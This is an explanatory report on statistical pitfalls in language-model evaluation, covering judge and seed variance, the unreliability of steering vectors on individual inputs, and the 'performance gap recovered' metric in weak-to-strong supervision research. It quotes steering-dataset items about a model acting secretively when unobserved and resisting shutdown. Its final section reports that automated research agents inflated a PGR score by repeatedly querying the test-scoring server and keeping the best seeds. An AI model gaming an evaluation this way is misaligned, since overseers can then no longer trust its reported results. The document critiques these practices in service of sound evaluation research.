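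Judge error affects comparisons between two methods less, because a judge that is equally strict with both adds the same error to each score, and the errors cancel in the paired difference. They don't fully cancel when the methods lead to different kinds of text and the judge is stricter with one kind. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning can change with the choice of safety evaluator.

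### Spending a fixed budget

Testers with a fixed budget can use these formulas to decide what to buy. Suppose they want the average over a wide population of prompts and can afford B answers, at the same cost each. With K answers to each of B/K prompts, the variance of the mean is

(K·Var(x) + E[σ_i²]) / B,

which is smallest when K is 1. New prompts are then always a better buy than repeated answers. Messing tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that bought new questions first.

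New prompts often cost more than new answers, since somebody has to write and check them. If a prompt costs c_item and an answer costs c_answer, the best number of answers per prompt is

K = √((c_item / c_answer) × (E[σ_i²] / Var(x))).

In Miller's example, prompts have success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average variance among answers to the same prompt, E[σ_i²], is twice the variance across prompts, Var(x). If a new prompt costs eight times as much as an answer, the best K is √(8 × 2), or four answers per prompt.

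Sometimes no more items are available. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on maths benchmarks, two of which have only 30 and 40 questions, and found that accuracy varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. They describe these figures as standard deviations, but random sampling on a 30-question test can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. They recommend averaging at least ten runs, which is a sensible way to estimate a model's score on those 30 questions but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on others.

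Extra judges are among the first things worth adding to an evaluation. In Messing's safety data, going from one judge and one wording of its instructions to three of each cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many judge calls. Running every combination of five wordings and three judges eight times took 120 times as many calls as the simplest design and cut the error by only another 5%.

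Extra training seeds usually cost the most, and testers need them only for claims about a training method, where they can be worth the cost. Suppose a safety score has a standard deviation of 4 points between seeds, and 440 prompts add a standard error of 2 points. With one seed, the total standard error is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 points. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to about 4.0, while training a second seed and testing it on the original prompts would reduce it to 3.5, and using five seeds would reduce it to 2.7. Chanin calls three seeds the minimum for separating seed variation from other sources of variation, and an estimate from three is still rough.

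These calculations need rough values for the variances, which testers rarely have in advance. Messing recommends a small pilot that varies items, wording and judges together. Testers can then divide each variance by the number of items, judges or seeds they plan to use, and spend the next part of the budget where it removes the most variance for the money. In Messing's applications, one or two sources usually accounted for most of the variance, and the largest was most often the choice of judge.

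When a decision depends on individual prompts, as it does when an attacker can retry, testers have to prioritize collecting repeated answers to each prompt. With a fixed budget, this means testing fewer prompts.

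## Measuring a steering vector's effect on each input

Most tests of steering vectors use multiple-choice questions with single-token answers, so one run with the vector and one without are enough to measure the effect on each question.

### How contrastive activation addition works

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from 2023, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers have found that some traits, such as truthfulness or a tendency to refuse, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these activations. A steering vector is an estimate of that direction.

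Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky and colleagues proposed in 2023, finds such a direction from pairs of answers.

1. Researchers collect questions with two answer options, one that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. One dataset is about whether the model believes that humans aren't watching it. A typical question asks whether the model would say "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved", and "Yes" is the matching answer.
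2. They add the letter of the matching answer to the end of the question, run the model, and record the activations at that letter in one chosen layer. They do the same with the letter of the other answer.
3. They subtract the activations for the non-matching answer from those for the matching answer, and average the difference over all N training questions.
4. When the model answers a new question, they add a multiple of this average to its activations at the same layer.

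If a(x, y⁺) stands for the activations with the matching answer and a(x, y⁻) for those with the other, the steering vector is

v = (1/N) Σ_i [a(x_i, y_i⁺) − a(x_i, y_i⁻)],

and the researchers add λv. The multiplier λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour. The method is cheap because it doesn't change the model's weights. However, every input gets the same push in the same direction, whatever the question.

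### The logit difference and steerability

Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. For a question with two options, the logit difference is

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻).

Counting only the two options, the probability of the matching answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). It is 50% when m is 0, 88% when m is 2 and 12% when m is −2.

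Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured m for each item at multipliers λ from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5 and fitted a straight line. They call the slope of that line steerability. If m rises steadily from −2 at λ = −1.5 to +1 at λ = 1.5, the steerability is 1. An item with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because the vector moves the model away from the behaviour it is meant to encourage.

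A researcher can fit the line to a single item or to the average of m over a whole dataset. Because every item uses the same seven multipliers, the slope of the average equals the average of the items' slopes. A dataset's steerability is therefore a mean effect, and it can be positive even when many items have negative slopes.

Braun and colleagues instead count an item as anti-steerable if m is lower at λ = 1 than at λ = 0. The two definitions can disagree. Suppose m rises steadily from −3 at λ = −1.5 to 0 at λ = 0, then falls steadily to −0.75 at λ = 1.5. The slope over all seven multipliers is +0.75, so the item is steerable by Tan and colleagues' definition. But the vector lowers m by 0.5 at λ = 1, so Braun and colleagues would count the item as anti-steerable. The change in m from λ = 0 matters more to someone who plans only to add the vector.

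### Reversed inputs in 40 datasets

Tan and colleagues describe their analysis as the first to report how steerability varies from one input to the next. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets. Nearly all the datasets came from a collection of questions written by a language model, on traits such as religious belief, narcissism, interest in power and reluctance to be shut down. They built each vector from 40% of a dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining half.

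The slopes varied widely within every dataset. On questions about whether the model would accept a new, neutral goal, most slopes clustered around a high median. On questions about preferring short-term rewards, they formed two clusters. In some datasets one cluster was below zero, and in many datasets where steering was weak, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets and found the same best layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the failures.

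The answer format explains part of the variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter stood for the matching answer, and whether that answer was Yes or No, so that the examples were split equally. Any difference between A and B should then cancel out of the average, but the vector's effect still depended on the letter. Steering worked better when the matching answer was B on questions about accepting a neutral goal, and when it was A in a dataset about the model's awareness of being a language model. Steering towards Yes was generally easier than towards No, while the preference between A and B followed no clear pattern across datasets.

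Such a bias could make half of the items anti-steerable. Suppose the behaviour itself adds 0.5 to the slope, and the letter adds 1 when the matching answer is B and subtracts 1 when it is A. Half of the items then have a slope of +1.5 and the other half −0.5. The mean is +0.5, and a plot of the slopes shows two clusters. In Tan and colleagues' data, the answer format explained a large part of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others, so there must be other causes.

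Adjusting the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't remove the bias, because that changes the starting value of m, not how much the vector shifts it. Testers can at least detect the bias by asking every question twice with the options swapped. If the swap reverses the sign of the slope, the vector affects the format at least as much as the behaviour.

### How far the results carry over

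Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' steerabilities. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues added Gemma-2-2B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and again found high correlations between every pair of models. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset.

They also built vectors under one prompt and tested them under another. To change the prompt, they would, for example, put "You believe you are being watched by humans" before the user's question, or replace the system message, which holds the model's standing instructions. Steerability under the original and changed prompts had a correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly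 under both prompts. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to use steering to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

These correlations all compare dataset averages. They suggest that a trait easy to steer in one model will probably be easy to steer in another, but they don't show that the same questions go wrong in both. The variance of the slopes within a dataset was also less consistent between models, with a correlation of 0.47.

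### Changing how the vector is built

Braun and colleagues studied whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. Using 36 of the model-written datasets, they built vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The types differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer letter, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether there were five worked examples. For every combination of dataset and prompt type, they trained on 250 questions and tested on 500.

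Averaged over the datasets, vectors from all seven prompt types moved the logit difference the right way, and no type was clearly better than the others. But with every type, the logit difference moved the wrong way on many test questions, about a third overall and between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. Vectors built from the same questions with different prompts could point in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles.

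An unlucky choice of training questions doesn't explain the failures. With 200 to 500 examples, vectors from different random samples of questions had a cosine similarity above 0.99. With only 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied a lot, so the choice of questions would also be a problem for a researcher with that little data.

Steering was more reliable when the training questions produced similar activation differences. The steering vector is the average of these differences, one per question, and Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average. Most of the differences pointed in a similar direction in the six datasets that were easiest to steer, but they were scattered in the six hardest, with some at right angles to the vector. Datasets with higher similarity had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

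A second predictor was how cleanly the activations for matching and non-matching answers separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index d′, which compares the gap between the two groups' means with the spread within each group. Researchers can compute both predictors from the training data before steering.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis posted online in February 2026, attributes the unreliability to a mismatch between the method and the model. CAA adds one fixed vector, but the model may represent the behaviour nonlinearly, in which case no single direction approximates it well. This explanation fits the two predictors, but the evidence is indirect because it consists of correlations across 36 datasets in one model. A strong effect of the answer letter could also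 scatter the activation differences, since the letter pushes them in opposite directions on the two halves of the questions.

### Reading the share of reversed inputs

The share of anti-steerable inputs counts signs and ignores sizes, so it can mislead on its own. Suppose that the effects on a dataset's items follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The share below zero is

Φ(−μ/τ),

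where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The share depends only on the ratio of the mean to the spread. It is 50% when μ is 0, about a third when μ is 0.43τ, and 3% when μ is 1.9τ.

A vector with no consistent effect on the behaviour, including one that points in a random direction, would therefore produce a share near 50%. Braun and colleagues' worst datasets look like failures to steer. Only a share well above 50% would show that a vector systematically encourages the opposite behaviour. The share also leaves out the size of the shifts. Tiny shifts mean the vector does almost nothing, while large shifts in both directions mean it strongly affects something other than the intended behaviour, as in the example with the answer letters.

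The table compares two invented vectors with the same share of anti-steerable items.

| | Weak vector | Strong vector |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in m | +0.05 | +2 |
| Standard deviation of the shift | 0.1 | 4 |
| Items that move the wrong way | 31% | 31% |
| Items where m falls by more than 1 | almost none | 23% |

If the matching answer starts at a probability of 50%, a fall of 0.05 in m lowers it to about 49%, while a fall of 1 lowers it to 27%. An operator could ignore the weak vector altogether, including its shifts in the wrong direction, but could not ignore such shifts from the strong vector.

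Braun and colleagues' overall figure of a third is also an average that hides differences between datasets. In some datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and few people would use a vector on such a behaviour after testing it. Someone who tests several vectors and keeps only those that work well should expect a share closer to the 3% end of the range, provided they check it on questions they didn't use to choose the vector.

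A negative shift doesn't always change the answer either. If m falls from 4 to 3, the probability of the matching answer drops from 98% to 95%, and the model still picks it. If m falls from 0.3 to −0.3, the probability drops from 57% to 43%, and the model switches answers. The number of changed answers therefore depends on how close the model was to a tie before steering. Testers can count how many answers the vector changed to the matching option and how many it changed away from it. These counts are easier to interpret than the share of negative logit shifts.

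Even the sign of the average effect can depend on whether it is measured in logit differences or probabilities. Suppose the logit difference m rises from 4 to 8 on one question and falls from 0.5 to −0.5 on another. The average logit difference rises by 1.5. But the probability on the first question was already 98% and rises by less than 2 points, while the probability on the second falls by 24 points, so the average probability falls by 11 points. The logit difference gives large weight to changes on questions where the model was already almost certain, and those changes have little effect on what it answers.

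### Free-form text and other models

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that free-form text is the setting that matters, but they used multiple choice because it gives an objective score. They cite earlier work in which a model's choice between two options usually matched how it wrote about the same subject. That supports using multiple choice to measure average effects, but it is weaker evidence that the same questions go wrong in both formats. Testers using free-form text would also need repeated samples to tell a real reversal from chance.

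Newer work suggests that results can differ between the two formats. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA to seven behaviours in four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Raj chose the layer and multiplier on one set of data, while limiting how much accuracy the model could lose on three general benchmarks, then tested the same settings on new data. The average behavioural effects carried over very well to the new data (rank correlation 0.945), but the effects in free-form text carried over unevenly.

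Staying within the accuracy limit was harder. Of the settings that passed the selection step, 37.5% also passed on new data with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. To pass, a setting had to improve the behaviour, and the lower end of the 95% interval for the accuracy change had to stay within the limit on every benchmark. Noise probably explains some of the failures at 1 point. If steering changes 3% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy doesn't change, but the lower end of the interval is still about −0.9 points.

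Raj's behavioural score is the average probability of the matching answer, so the correlation of 0.945 shows that the mean is reproducible. The correlation could be this high even if steering shifted the answers to a constant share of questions in the wrong direction.

The effects of other kinds of steering also vary a lot between models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that the original researchers had tried on only a few models. One of them, DoLa, favours factual answers by comparing the model's predictions at its final layer with those at an earlier layer. They ran DoLa on ten models with the best settings for each, and accuracy on one measure of truthfulness improved in two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

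Da Silva and colleagues tested the other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, on up to 36 models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Both methods are meant to compress worked examples into a vector, so that a model can do a simple task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without being given any examples. The table shows how often they succeeded across combinations of model and task, compared with the same model's accuracy when given five examples.

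| Share of five-example accuracy reached | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, best settings | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, since they use the best layer for each combination. They also seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. But the methods differ, and a high rank correlation between two models only means that the datasets come in a similar order. Steering can still be much weaker in one model than in the other. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and training and found no clear pattern. Their experiments needed access to the models' activations, so they used only open models. The same restriction applies to outside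 researchers who want to test commercial models.

How well steering works also depends on the type of behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score the free-form answers from 0 to 100 on how strongly they showed the behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a simple instruction in the prompt scored 87.9. For misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. Steering did much worse than prompting at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and types of person such as pirates or vegans (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen dispositions the model already has but can't easily supply the knowledge needed to imitate someone like Marie Curie.

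The trait score alone makes steering look better than it was. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, while the two prompting baselines scored 78.6 and 82.4. Coherence averaged 49.3 for steering and about 88 for prompting. As the multiplier grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

Bas and Novak also found that a larger difference between the positive and negative examples did not predict better steering. The correlation across the 50 behaviours was −0.045, with a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a strong relationship is unlikely. This result and Braun and colleagues' could both hold, because Braun and colleagues' d′ accounts for the spread within each group, while Bas and Novak used only the size of the difference. A large gap between two averages is little help if the individual examples are widely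 scattered. The studies also measured success differently, one with logits and the other with a judge's score of the text.

### Predicting failures and adapting to the input

One response is to predict which concepts will be hard to steer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's own final output step to the activations at an intermediate layer and scores the layer by how often this already gives the correct next word. The method needs no training. Across 24 concepts in five models, the best score over all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. A score from a small model also predicted steering in larger ones.

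Billa found these correlations using concepts with two possible answers and consistent question templates. Across five task families that were more varied, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. The method also predicts whether a concept is steerable on average, not which prompts steering will fail on.

Other researchers adapt the steering to each input. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to tell undesired content, such as toxic text, from neutral text. For each token, the classifier's output h is between 0 and 1, and the new activations are

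(1 − h) × original + h × steered.

Neutral text stays almost unchanged, so the model loses less of its general ability. In tests, this gave a better balance between reducing toxicity and preserving performance than earlier conditional methods. However, the classifier estimates only whether an input needs steering, not whether the vector will push it in the right direction, so an anti-steerable input that needs steering would get the full push in the wrong direction.

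In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) also vary the steering direction, calculating a separate one for each activation from nearby desired and undesired examples. Their method weakens or withholds steering when a prompt is far from all the examples, because there is then little evidence that steering will work. They report better results than earlier methods in nearly every combination of model and task. Withholding steering on unfamiliar prompts would not remove the problem that Tan and colleagues found, because their anti-steerable questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. Varying the direction might help with those questions, but showing this would require counting the inputs on which steering has the opposite of its intended effect.

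Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, report how many prompts move in the intended direction. They keep the steering vector fixed and vary its multiplier for each prompt. The similarity between the prompt's activations and the vector sets a range of plausible multipliers. They try several from that range and keep one based on the logit difference it produces. On ten of the model-written datasets, 65.7% to 77.6% of prompts moved in the intended direction, with an average of 74%. About a quarter therefore resisted or moved the wrong way, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number remain resistant.

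This was 24.8 points better than ordinary CAA, but CAA was a weak baseline. The difference implies that CAA moved only about 49% of prompts the right way, which is no better than chance. Becker and colleagues' method also picks multipliers by their measured effect on the logits, which is straightforward when the tester knows the intended option. An operator steering free-form text has no such label, so the share of resistant prompts could be higher in practice.

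The share of prompts that moved the right way also varied by model, at 94.1% on Llama-3.2-3B but only 61.7% on the larger Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning reached 88.8%, compared with 77.6% for the adaptive vector. Larger multipliers are not an easy way to close that gap, because Becker and colleagues found that extreme values improved the logit difference while the text drifted from its meaning.

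## Reading "performance gap recovered" in weak-to-strong experiments

A steering vector's effect on a question is a difference between two scores. Weak-to-strong researchers usually report a ratio instead, the performance gap recovered, calculated from the scores of three models. The ratio lets them compare results across tasks, but it becomes unreliable when the three scores are close together.

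### How the experiment works

Developers train chat models largely on people's judgements of which answers are better. This gets harder as models produce work that people can't judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed studying the problem with existing models, using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the future system. For each task they took three steps.

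1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels for one part of the data. This model is the weak supervisor, and its score on separate test questions is the weak score.
2. The weak supervisor labelled another part of the data, making mistakes, and they fine-tuned the large model on those labels. The large model is the student.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the ceiling.

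The performance gap recovered is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has closed 18 points of a 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from true labels.

A student can outperform its supervisor because a large model may already understand the task well from its earlier training. The weak labels then mainly have to indicate which task the researchers want. But the student may instead learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training on the weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0.

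*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the same three steps and notes that later work has adopted them, but researchers don't always measure the end points in the same way. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) takes the weak score from small chat models, whereas Burns and colleagues mostly fine-tuned small base models for the task. A different weak score gives a different PGR for the same student.

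### Results on three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed in training compute by up to seven orders of magnitude. They converted 22 language datasets into yes-or-no questions and tested the models on these, on chess puzzles, and on reward modelling (predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred).

| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What raised it |
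|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median of 22) | Above 0.2 even across very large gaps in model size, often above 0.5 for the largest students | An added confidence term in training: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size | Training through a chain of intermediate-sized models |
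| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels: a gain of about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence term rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they disagree with the weak labels. The paper's abstract highlights the gain from this term. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole performance gap, but on others the term helped little or made the student worse, particularly when the supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues say that none of their methods works consistently in every setting.

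Burns and colleagues summarised the language results with a median, which a single outlying dataset can't distort. However, the ten lowest PGRs could be far below zero without changing the median of the 22 datasets. An appendix plots the accuracy on every dataset, so readers can see the spread. But they replaced the dataset names with random numbers for confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell whether the poor results include the four ethics datasets.

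### Why researchers use a ratio

A gain of five points means different things on balanced yes-or-no questions, where random guessing gets 50%, and on chess puzzles, where it gets almost nothing. The starting score also matters within one kind of task. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a study of models that improve by training on their own outputs, notes that an ability that starts lower will gain more points for the same effort, so it divides each gain by the gap between the starting score and a perfect score. PGR does the same, but replaces the perfect score with the score the strong model can reach with true labels. This is a fairer target when a task is too hard for the model or its answer key has errors.

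An image experiment by Burns and colleagues shows the effect of the division. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. Burns and colleagues used its labels to train a simple classifier on top of each of two stronger vision models.

| Strong model | Ceiling | Student | Gain over the supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 4.1 points | 0.578 |
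| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 7.6 points | 0.415 |

The ViT student is the better choice for someone who needs an image classifier, because it is more accurate. But its PGR shows that training on weak labels left more of its ability unused. The column of gains alone would suggest that weak supervision worked better for the stronger model.

Multiplying all three scores by the same number, or adding the same number to each, leaves PGR unchanged, but other changes of scale can alter it. In the 60, 78 and 90 example, replacing each accuracy with its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, lowers the PGR from 0.6 to 0.48. PGRs from papers that use different metrics therefore aren't directly comparable, even if the models and questions are the same.

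### Small gaps make the ratio unstable

On a second hypothetical task, the weak supervisor scores 70, the student 73 and the ceiling model 75, so the PGR is again 0.6. If each score could be off by up to one point, the true PGR could be as low as 0.2 (with scores of 71, 72 and 76) or as high as 1.0 (with scores of 69, 74 and 74). The same measurements are therefore compatible with a student that learned little beyond its supervisor and with one that matched the ceiling.

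One-point errors change the PGR much less on the task with scores of 60, 78 and 90, where it can range from 16/30 (0.53) to 20/30 (0.67). In general, errors of up to e points in each score can move the PGR by as much as 2e divided by the gap. A one-point error is realistic, because at accuracies around 73% a test needs about 2,000 questions to bring the standard error down to one point.

All three errors rarely take their worst values together. If they are independent and each score has a standard error of σ, then

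SE(PGR) ≈ (σ / gap) × √(1 + PGR² + (1 − PGR)²).

If σ is one point, this gives 0.25 for the five-point gap and 0.04 for the 30-point gap. Testing the three models on the same questions cancels much of this error but does not reduce the variation between training seeds.

By the same formula, the image results are less clear-cut. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The standard error is then roughly 0.08 for the PGR of 0.578 and roughly 0.03 for the PGR of 0.415, not counting variation from training. The ResNet student leads in PGR by less than two standard errors, while the ViT student leads in accuracy by about five.

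Published margins on PGR can leave out part of the error. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, a ceiling of 0.898, and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. These figures imply a gap of about 0.212 between the weak score and the ceiling. Dividing the student's margin of 0.009 by that gap gives 0.042, the same as the reported margin on the PGR. That margin therefore seems to include only the variation in the student's accuracy, and not any uncertainty in the weak score or the ceiling.

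### Averaging the ratio over datasets

Small gaps distort results most when researchers average PGR over several datasets. Suppose the weak supervisor, student and ceiling model score 60, 78 and 90 on task A, and 80, 79 and 82 on task B. The student recovers 18 points of a 30-point gap on A and loses one point against a two-point gap on B, so its PGR is 60% on A and −50% on B, which average to 5%.

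| | Change from weak to student | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | +18 | 30 | 0.60 |
| Task B | −1 | 2 | −0.50 |
| Mean of the two PGRs | | | 0.05 |
| Pooled PGR | +17 | 32 | 0.53 |

The mean makes it look as if weak supervision achieved almost nothing, because a one-point loss on B nearly cancels an 18-point gain on A. The pooled PGR adds up the changes, adds up the gaps and divides once. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses PGR to study models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, also averages the underlying scores before taking a ratio, because PGR can become arbitrarily large when the two end points are similar.

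Pooling is equivalent to averaging the PGRs with each dataset weighted by its gap. Task A gets 94% of the weight, so the loss on B barely shows in the pooled figure. If B measured whether the model refuses dangerous requests, that one-point loss could matter more than the 18-point gain on A. The pooled figure is a better summary of how much ability the weak labels brought out overall, but it can't replace a table of the separate datasets.

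EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B. Training with the confidence term did better than ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. Two tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. These are weaker evidence of an improvement than the p-value of about 0.013 that a test counting only wins would give.

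One of these, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the differences by size. With 16 wins and five losses of similar size, its p-value would be about 0.02, so the losses must have been larger than the typical win. The evidence for an average benefit is weak, and the pattern resembles the mixed intervention from the start of this report, which helps on most items and does harm on the rest.

### Tasks with no gap to recover

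When the weak supervisor and the ceiling model score the same, PGR is undefined. When the supervisor scores higher, the denominator is negative, so better students get lower PGRs. Suppose the weak score is 82 and the ceiling is 80. A student that scores 78, worse than both, gets a PGR of −4/−2, or 2.0. A student that scores 84, better than both, gets 2/−2, or −1.0. The supervisor can outscore the ceiling model because of noise, or because the larger model really is worse at the task, which Burns and colleagues found on some datasets even with true labels.

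Researchers usually drop such tasks. EleutherAI started with 25 datasets and dropped four on which all three models were nearly perfect, including three from ETHICS, a collection of questions about moral judgement. This was reasonable, because the student had nothing to recover and had lost nothing, but the results apply only to tasks with room for improvement. In the invented example, dropping task B would raise the mean PGR from 0.05 to 0.6 and hide the only task on which weak supervision did harm. Researchers who drop a task can still report the student's raw change on it.

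A cut-off also introduces a bias, because it applies to the measured gap and not the true one. Suppose a rule drops every task with a measured gap under four points, and one task has a true gap of two. That task is kept only if the weak score came out too low, the ceiling too high, or both. If its measured gap is four and the two scores are equally noisy, then on average the weak score is one point too low and the ceiling one point too high. A student that truly does no better than its supervisor will then seem to have recovered one point of four, a PGR of 0.25, while one that truly matches the ceiling will seem to have recovered three points, a PGR of 0.75. Researchers can avoid most of this bias by choosing the tasks with one half of the test questions and calculating PGR on the other half.

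### Which questions the student got right

Two students with the same PGR may answer different questions correctly. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, and the ceiling model answers those 60 and 30 more. One student answers all 60 correctly, plus 18 of the 30. Another answers 28 of the 30 correctly but gets ten of the 60 wrong. Both score 78 and have a PGR of 0.6. An operator who plans to replace the supervisor with the second student would want to know about the ten questions that only the supervisor got right.

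The same problem arises when researchers try to correct scores on contaminated benchmarks, where a model has seen test questions in training. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes a correction that leaves scores too low on half of the questions and too high by the same amount on the other half. The average gap to a clean model is then zero, although the correction has not restored the score on any question. The paper recommends averaging the absolute difference on each question instead. Researchers could use the same measure to compare a student with the ceiling model. Two ceiling models trained with different seeds will also disagree on some questions, so researchers would need that disagreement as a baseline.

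Burns and colleagues compared the student's and supervisor's individual answers by measuring agreement, the share of test questions on which the two answers match. On a yes-or-no task, a perfect student would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on exactly 60% of questions. After ordinary training, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some of its mistakes. The confidence term lowered agreement mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong, which is what researchers want.

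How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on what kind they are. Burns and colleagues built several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors, for example by flipping labels at random or flipping the labels of the longest prompts. The students' PGRs varied widely across these sets. A student can average out random errors because they are hard to imitate, but it quickly learns a rule such as "long prompts get the wrong label".

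In an extreme version, each prompt included a sentence giving the weak supervisor's answer, which made imitation trivial. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. A high PGR with a small model as supervisor is therefore weak evidence about human supervisors, because their mistakes may be much easier for a very capable model to predict.

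### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most striking recent PGR comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to find better weak-to-strong training methods. Each copy had a sandbox for running experiments and access to a shared forum and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions submitted to it. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred.

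Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic then applied the agents' two best methods to two other tasks, judging whether solutions to math and coding problems were correct.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
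| Best human-tuned baseline | 0.23 | not stated | about half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second-best method | not stated | 0.75 | made results worse |

An average over the three tasks would give the best method about 0.79 and hide the drop on coding. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, that the second method failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's predictions before any training, which were much poorer on code than on mathematics.

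The 0.97 also needs some caution because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, though they had no access to the test labels. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data for choosing between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models with different seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation.

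Picking the best seed can raise PGR without any improvement in the method. If the student's accuracy varies by one point between seeds and the gap is ten points, the PGR varies by 0.1, and the best of 20 seeds will on average score about 0.19 above the mean. Averaging the predictions of many seeds, as one of the agents' methods did with 16, is legitimate, but if the ceiling is a single model, part of the student's PGR may come from the averaging, which would have improved the ceiling too.

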